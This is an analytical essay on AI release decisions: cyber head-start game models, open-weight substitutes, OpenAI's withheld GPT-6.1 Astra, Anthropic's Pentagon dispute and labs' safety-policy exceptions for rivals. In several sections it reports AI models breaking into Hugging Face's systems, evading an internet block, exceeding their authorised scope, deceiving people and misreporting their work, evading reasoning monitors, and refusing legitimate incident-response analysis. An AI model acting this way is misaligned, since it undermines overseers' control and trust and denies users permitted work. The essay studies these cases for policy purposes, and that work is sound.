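Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat the same decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can give a new model to both sides immediately, give it to the defender up to 48 weeks before the attacker gets it, or withhold it from both. Anyone without the new model uses the previous generation.

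The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch.

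Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the model. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results. For an attacker using Mythos Preview, the estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit. A working exploit therefore takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks on average. The same calculation for a single flaw gives these times:

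| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides have a better model, both work faster, but the attacker still finishes first. The patch comes first only when the defender alone has the new model. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level of capability. When they upgraded both sides together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in the full game, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's score hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. The score improved to −9.47 when the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6.

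The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps, but its own estimates suggest this is only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would have an exploit after 39. The defender fell behind with later models because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chance of successfully testing a patch only tripled.

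The laboratory's payoff is

defender's score − *c* × weeks withheld from the attacker

where *c* is the weekly cost of delay. This single number has to stand for the whole opportunity cost of refusal, including lost sales. Landolt and colleagues set *c* at 0.05, on a scale where a week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw costs the defender 1. With two flaws, the best head start is then 24 weeks. It improves the defender's score by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, and the delay costs 1.2. Keeping the attacker on the older model for all 48 weeks would improve the score by 3.75 and cost 2.4, so the second 24 weeks would buy very little.

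To allow for disagreement among the AI personas, the researchers repeated the one-flaw calculation with 150 random draws for each of four successive model upgrades. Some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of draws. For the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best length was typically 12 weeks, and in most draws it was between 9 and 15. The finding that a head start helps is therefore more reliable than any particular length, which depends on the number of flaws and on a delay cost that the researchers chose because they could not get one from public data.

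Anthropic's nine weeks are at the short end of that range and far below 24. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because public release in the game gives the attacker the complete model, while Fable 5's filters were supposed to limit attackers to the help they could get from an older model. As long as the filters work, Glasswing members keep their head start after the public launch.

### How quickly substitutes arrived

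Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker can get the new model only from the laboratory. With Commey's rate of 0.95, adversaries would find a substitute within 24 weeks about 36% of the time. Adding this possibility to the game would presumably shorten the best head start, because every week of delay would still be a loss to the laboratory, but some of those weeks would protect nobody.

Recent tests suggest that substitutes arrive faster than Commey assumes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. An average wait of six months means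 a rate of 2 a year, about twice Commey's. At that rate, the illustrative nine-week head start still succeeds 25% of the time, but adversaries would find a substitute within 24 weeks about 60% of the time.

A fairly regular lag also differs from Commey's constant rate, because it makes an open-weight substitute unlikely in the first two months and very likely by the end of a year. A thief could still steal the weights on the first day. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once one developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls dramatically. The substitution rate should then rise over time, so assuming a constant rate probably overstates the threat to a short head start and understates the threat to a long one.

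Open-weight releases are a further problem for Commey's argument. He assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but both can download published weights on the same day. If most substitutes come from such releases, withholding delays both groups by roughly the same amount, apart from differences due to theft and the cost of running the model. Running one can be expensive, since the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3, which a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to have.

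Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that K3 produced a complete exploit for none of 41 browser flaws, while the best models did so for about 20. K3 did finish a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In July, then, K3 was already usable against a weak network, but it could not replace Mythos for an attacker who needed an exploit for a well-defended browser.

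In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he thinks GLM-5.3 had by October reached the level that alarmed people about Mythos in April. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures then made him nervous about that judgement, though he largely stood by it.

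If Lambert is right, both papers may overstate what a delay prevents. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months repairing software with Mythos and other models, so its effects are poor evidence of what the same abilities would have done in April. The disclosures are also hard to interpret, because people report flaws to get them fixed.

### What the laboratory wants

The laboratory in Landolt and colleagues' game counts all of the defender's losses as its own. A real company might count far fewer. If it counted a tenth of them, the 24-week head start would be worth 0.35 to it but still cost 1.2, so it would choose a much shorter one or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory weighing its private costs may choose a shorter head start than is best for society.

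Commey points out that private interest can also lead to too much restriction. A laboratory that keeps its model behind controlled access earns subscription revenue, collects data on how people use it and makes customers dependent on its service. It gets these benefits whether or not the restriction gives defenders any time, while the defenders it excludes go without protection. A company may instead publish too readily, to set a technical standard or make a competitor's product less valuable, while misuse harms other people.

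Profit motivates a company to grant access to paying customers, but not necessarily to everyone. A long restricted period is therefore hard to judge from outside, since a cautious company and one protecting its revenue might run the same programme. Commey's proposal would help distinguish the two by tying early access to results, such as tested patches and coverage of open-source projects. The decision would be reopened if defenders failed to deliver those results or a foreign developer published a comparable model.

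### When the model itself is the danger

Both papers treat a model as a tool that does harm only when a person misuses it. On that view, it is safe to give the model to a trusted defender or keep it inside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Restricting outsiders' access could not have prevented this, because no outsider had the model.

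The response to the break-in supports Commey's concern about defenders. Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models they tried first refused to examine real attack code. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines.

If a system might act dangerously on its own, each defender's copy could also cause a disaster, so early access would add to the risk it was meant to reduce. The gatekeeper would need the system itself to become safer during the delay, and neither paper includes a way for that to happen.

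## Refusals made at a cost: GPT-6.1 Astra and the Pentagon dispute

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, and customers would have let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. The danger came from the model's own behaviour, so waiting could help only if OpenAI used the time to change the model or the controls around it.

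Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

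Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which probably raised both the value of releasing it and the chance of disaster. An agent that persists through obstacles can finish more of a customer's work, but it is also more likely to work around missing permissions.

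OpenAI could not have solved this by choosing its customers more carefully. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the launch of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it limited that model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. That protects against malicious users, but GPT-6.1 Astra might have exceeded its instructions even while working for an honest user.

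### Why OpenAI could afford to wait

The timing was awkward. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to start the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Both companies were also preparing to go public and wanted to convince investors that they were growing fast.

But OpenAI had three other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI and its customers went without that improvement for a time, but they still had a frontier model to use.

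OpenAI also had its own reasons to fear a bad launch. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 20 September another model, still in training, got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot, and OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for later that week. A product that ignored its permissions would have given OpenAI's critics more evidence.

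In the earlier example, a company released a dangerous system because it bore only a tenth of the loss. OpenAI would have borne a much larger share of the loss from a bad launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. Its decision is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do with a reliable, profitable model whose dangers fell mainly on other people.

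### Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). That was 50 days after the refusal and 17 to 47 days after OpenAI's planned October launch.

A delay this short is easy to justify. Suppose the improvement over GPT-6 Astra was worth 10 units of value a year and a disaster would destroy 1,000. A delay of 47 days gives up about 1.3 units, so it is worthwhile if the extra work lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.13 percentage points. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a gatekeeper who expects to fix a fault within weeks has a much easier decision than one who may have to refuse for years.

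After the wait, customers got a better and cheaper model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price of input and output tokens by 20%.

The safety results were less impressive. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. In some tests the new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

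OpenAI may have set its standard for release at roughly the level of the model it was already selling. It kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal because it was worse than its predecessor, but released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about as good. That standard would prevent a sharp decline but would not require models to become safer as they become more capable. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to get harder.

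OpenAI had also changed its procedures. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the system card, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Better controls could justify releasing a model whose tendencies had barely improved, but that argument is weaker if the model can evade monitoring.

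OpenAI refused to release one version of the model, but for customers this meant only a short delay. OpenAI's November account says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed "more time", although early reports had called the launch cancelled. OpenAI had planned from the start to keep the base model and train it further for later versions. The decision still took some restraint, because OpenAI could have launched in October and promised to fix the faults afterwards.

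### Models that only their makers could use

A developer can lose much less by holding a model back if its own staff keep using it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Claude Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it but used it "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and data generation. Model 2 shows that a company can keep a model from customers without falling behind in research, but it is a poor example of a company giving up a product, because Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to sell.

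Outsiders can also benefit from a withheld model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and separate programs then checked the proof. Two organisations from the Lean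 community certified it the next day.

A proof suits a contained system even better than the drug designs considered earlier, because nobody has to test it on patients or trust the AI that wrote it. Once Anthropic had published the proof, releasing the model would have added almost nothing to the value of this one result, even though its total value was enormous.

Release would also have let people outside Anthropic ask the model other questions. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, and outsiders could not ask the model that helped write it to explain it. The developer also chooses which problems to work on. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Navier–Stokes effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems. A company is unlikely to spend that much on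 a problem that interests only a few specialists.

Such a success can also increase the pressure to release a model, because people see what they are missing. But a company that has just gone public benefits from a famous result whether or not it sells the model that produced it. Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, in which the company raised a record $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Investors had already bought their shares by then, and Alpöge said he would have finished sooner if he could.

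### Employees who fear that profit will decide

Four days after the proof came out, Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises the sources' claims: some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and staff had sometimes been unable to control systems during tests.

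Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. According to Yeni Şafak, they also debated whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies permanently. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported another option, which was to give outsiders limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A mathematician could then get proofs from a model without being able to let it act freely on the internet.

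Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several employees feared executives would put profit before safety, and felt their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These accounts are evidence of distrust among people who know the models well, but they describe no case in which executives overruled a safety decision, and two months earlier OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, that refusal lasted only weeks, and the employees were worried about systems that might need to stay contained much longer.

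OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. That delay is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than the statement is, although Anthropic's account does not include the delay's length or cost.

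The break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that Anthropic's remark about internal models is correct. When the model in training reached a public chatbot in September, a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took roughly two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. A model that writes code and runs experiments for thousands of employees has considerable freedom to act, even if its developer has never released it.

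The remark also complicates the lone gatekeeper's test, in which refusal scored zero because the contained system was assumed to be harmless. If internal use instead carries a 3% chance of disaster and release would raise it to 5%, then with a loss of 1,000, release adds 20 to the expected loss for a benefit of about 10, and the gatekeeper should still refuse. If internal use carries a 4.5% chance and release would still raise it to 5%, release adds only 5, and the same gatekeeper should release. A company could therefore use the danger of its internal models as an argument for selling them. Restricting internal use as well would be safer, but the company would then lose the coding help and the proofs that made it bearable to keep the model inside.

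### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how Claude could be used. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks, and the military had been using Claude since March 2025. The company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Lifting the limit on weapons would have been a release in the sense of giving the model more freedom to act, since it could have helped select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The limit on surveillance concerned what officials could do with a model they already had.

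The sequence of events below combines National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision* and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on Anthropic's court filing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Pentagon began using Claude under a usage policy written for government |
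| July 2025 | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
| September 2025 | The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and talks began about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform |
| 27 February 2026 | President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain |
| 3 March 2026 | Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" |
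| 27 August 2026 | A federal court in California set aside a designation made under one law |
| 25 September 2026 | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by 2–1, a designation made under another |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic says it agreed during the negotiations to drop every restriction except those two. After Hegseth's finding, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

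The government's strongest argument is that a military needs to know the tools it plans around will work, and a supplier that can retrain a model can change what it will do. In the majority opinion, quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. There is also a case for leaving such decisions to an elected government, which answers to voters and courts in a way a company does not.

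Anthropic replies that Congress wrote the law for hostile foreign actors, and that the majority had extended it to potentially every government contractor. It also says the Pentagon skipped the notice it owed the company and was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. The Pentagon could read Anthropic's limits before signing, so they were very different from a hidden flaw. If it found them unacceptable, it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The Pentagon's worry about unreliable software does extend to contractors, whose products might also refuse a task, but banning all Anthropic products from their Pentagon work is a broad remedy for two prohibited uses.

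### Two courts and two laws

The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law before the California court defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The law before the appeals court refers to "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the company's motives did not matter.

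The courts disagreed about retaliation. The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, while the appeals court rejected the company's claim that the government was punishing it for its views. Either designation alone would have hurt Anthropic, so its victory in California did not end the ban.

On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, saying it raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending and the ban remained in force.

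The majority's reasoning creates a problem for safeguards. A restriction that exists only in a contract works only if the customer obeys it, so a developer that takes a danger seriously will usually train the model to refuse. Under this ruling, that training counted as manipulation, so a supplier with a weaker safeguard might have been in a stronger legal position.

### How the buyer raised the price

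At first Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract and a place on GenAI.mil. This was an ordinary inducement, since the Pentagon offered money for something Anthropic did not want to provide. The designation added a penalty, because Anthropic also lost business with defence contractors, including any that had no interest in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

This was a threat, under the usual distinction between offers and threats, if the baseline is a customer who dislikes the terms and buys elsewhere. The government could argue for a different baseline, in which no company is entitled to a place in the military's supply chain, so Anthropic lost nothing that belonged to it. The first baseline fits better because the ban restricted what other companies could use, not only what the Pentagon bought.

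Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its money came from elsewhere. Its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April, so the whole contract was worth less than 1% of a year's sales. The business it lost with contractors may have been worth more, but investors still put a record sum into the company in November with the ban in place. A small firm that sold mainly to the military would have had to choose between keeping its limits and staying in business.

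Anthropic's refusal also deprived the Pentagon of two uses of Claude, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon gave up all the others when it ordered Claude's removal. Officials may have expected other suppliers to replace Claude, or may have thought the principle was worth a temporary loss. If a rival's model can do the same work, the refusal has kept Claude out of those two uses but has not prevented them.

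Other AI companies can now see what they might lose by refusing in a similar way. Anthropic warns in its petition that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). A company that objects to a military use may therefore give way before negotiations begin, and nobody outside it would learn that it had considered refusing.

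## Written promises to hold back and their exceptions for rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 refusals case by case, but AI developers have also published policies that say in advance when they will hold back a dangerous system. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies and found a common commitment to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate protections are in place, but no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The policies cover training and internal use as well as sales, so release here can mean giving a system either more users or more freedom to act.

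### Promising before the value is visible

A company usually makes such a promise before it knows what the system will be worth. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and the company expects release to be worth 10. By the lone gatekeeper's test, it should refuse to release whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1%, so it gives up nothing by promising to refuse. If the finished model turns out to be worth 100, the same test supports release at any risk up to about 9%. At a risk of 5%, the company's expected gain from breaking its promise is 45 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000). This is a commitment problem, because the promise changes the decision only when the risk is between about 1% and 9%, and in that range the company no longer wants to keep it.

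Breaking the promise may sometimes be right, for instance if the AI offers a cure that nobody foresaw. But the people who estimate the value of release often stand to profit from it, while much of the loss could fall on others. A binding promise protects those others, though it also means that some releases will be refused by mistake.

A company that writes its own policy can also change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the board to change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and does not require Anthropic to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, a board member defended the more flexible version as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached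 the Sirens so that he could not give in to them.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause development whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own.

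Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or would dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

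Anthropic's promise to delay applies mainly when it would lose little ground to rivals by delaying. The promise does not cover a close race in which one rival has weak protections. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it does not promise to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so the case the promise leaves out may be the usual one.

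The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it itself finds reasonable. He would still rather Anthropic retreat openly than quietly break the old promise later or change it just before a release.

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. The timing fits the commitment problem but does not show that the model prompted the change. Anthropic then withheld Mythos from the public, although its policy did not require this. A company can therefore hold back without a binding promise, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so.

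### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI kept its requirements but added an exception when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Critics singled out that line at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but still uses the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks.

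To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Overall risk should be hard to judge for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes exceeded its instructions, because a rival's careless release would not make OpenAI's own agent safer.

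Google DeepMind (2025) took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said these would reduce the risk to society only "if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Version 3.1, published in April 2026, raised the security standard for misuse risks and added a section on governance. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

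| Company | What triggers the exception | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, add no meaningful risk overall, stay more protective | Public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic (2026) | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk rivals already pose | Board and Trust must approve the risk report if this argument plays a major role | Risk report compares Anthropic with rivals and describes the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to encourage regulation |
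| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other organisations do not provide similar protection | None in the clause | None in the clause |

The texts differ most when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has changed the risks. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has good evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. On paper, then, OpenAI remains bound by its requirements when it is unsure, while Anthropic can choose whether to delay. Anthropic has stricter disclosure duties, though it can redact the public version of a risk report.

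OpenAI's requirements may still be weak in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves the necessary level of assurance vague. A company with vague requirements can lower its standard without using an exception.

OpenAI is not known to have used its clause, and would have to announce it if it did. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". But it had already pointed to rivals' models to play down the bypass of Fable 5's filters. It would be hard to tell if Google relied on its wording, since the company can decline to follow a recommendation without announcing it.

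### Whether the exceptions do more harm than good

One argument for an exception is that a single company's refusal may prevent little. Under the earlier inequality with rivals, a company that expects to lose its market has more reason to release as a rival's release becomes more likely. If it refuses, it could also lose the revenue, researchers and political influence it needs to make other companies safer. A promise also offers little protection if nobody expects the company to keep it in a close race. Conditional promises can encourage restraint if each company can see that the others are keeping theirs.

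But in Gan's model of three laboratories, restraint by one still reduced the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. Anthropic's history also weakens the claim that a company loses its influence by holding back. The company held back the first Claude and probably lost its chance to lead in consumer AI, yet it still became one of the most powerful companies in the field. A much longer pause might have turned out differently.

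The stronger objection is that one company's exception can trigger another's. Suppose three companies each have a 5% chance, in a given year, of weakening their safeguards for reasons of their own. If all their promises are unconditional, each company's chance of having weak safeguards is 5%. If each company weakens its safeguards as soon as another does, the chance that all three end up with weak safeguards is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. OpenAI's condition about staying more protective would limit how far safeguards fall, but a company could meet it with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

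Good practices can spread in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. This is his account of his own firm, but it has some support. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic sets an example by staying near the front, which also pushes its rivals to race, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

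### A letter asking for the means to slow down

Employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, tried to keep any one company from having to hold back alone. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Nolan (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

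The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies' staff gave up little by signing it. Its timing is also a reason to take it seriously, because people can agree on tools for slowing down more easily before they know who will be ahead when those tools are needed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi argues that it will be too late if nobody lays the groundwork in advance. He also quotes OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company says it expects that the world may need to pace AI development at some point.

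The tools would mainly reduce the fear that rivals will not slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. If the race is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, reliable evidence that everyone had slowed might be enough to make companies hold back. The tools would not reduce the value a company gives up by waiting.

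Companies can share evidence more easily than they can agree on a speed. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In *AIPolitics 29*, Saunders (2026) says that antitrust law is the obstacle and that Congress has already written the bill the companies asked for.

Amodei also explains why he came to favour slowing down. In 2023, he writes, researchers could have done little with extra time because models were too weak to be useful for studying the dangers that mattered. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he argues that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom makes a similar argument for pausing once a system exists.

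### Amodei's plan for a law

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked the protections its abilities required. After a large advance in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

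Outside testing would make it harder for a company with a great deal to gain to rely on its own reassuring evidence. Rivals would also learn about each other's safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic need to know about to apply their policies. But the company would still lose as much by waiting. thezvi points out that the major laboratories already use outside testers, and doubts that tests or audits will matter unless failing them has consequences. He adds that evaluators have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

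The power to block releases would provide consequences and reduce the fear of losing to a domestic rival, since the agency could also stop the rival from releasing an equally dangerous system. But release would still be valuable, and companies and customers would pressure the agency instead. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, after informal negotiations. A law with clear procedures would at least make such pressure easier to see.

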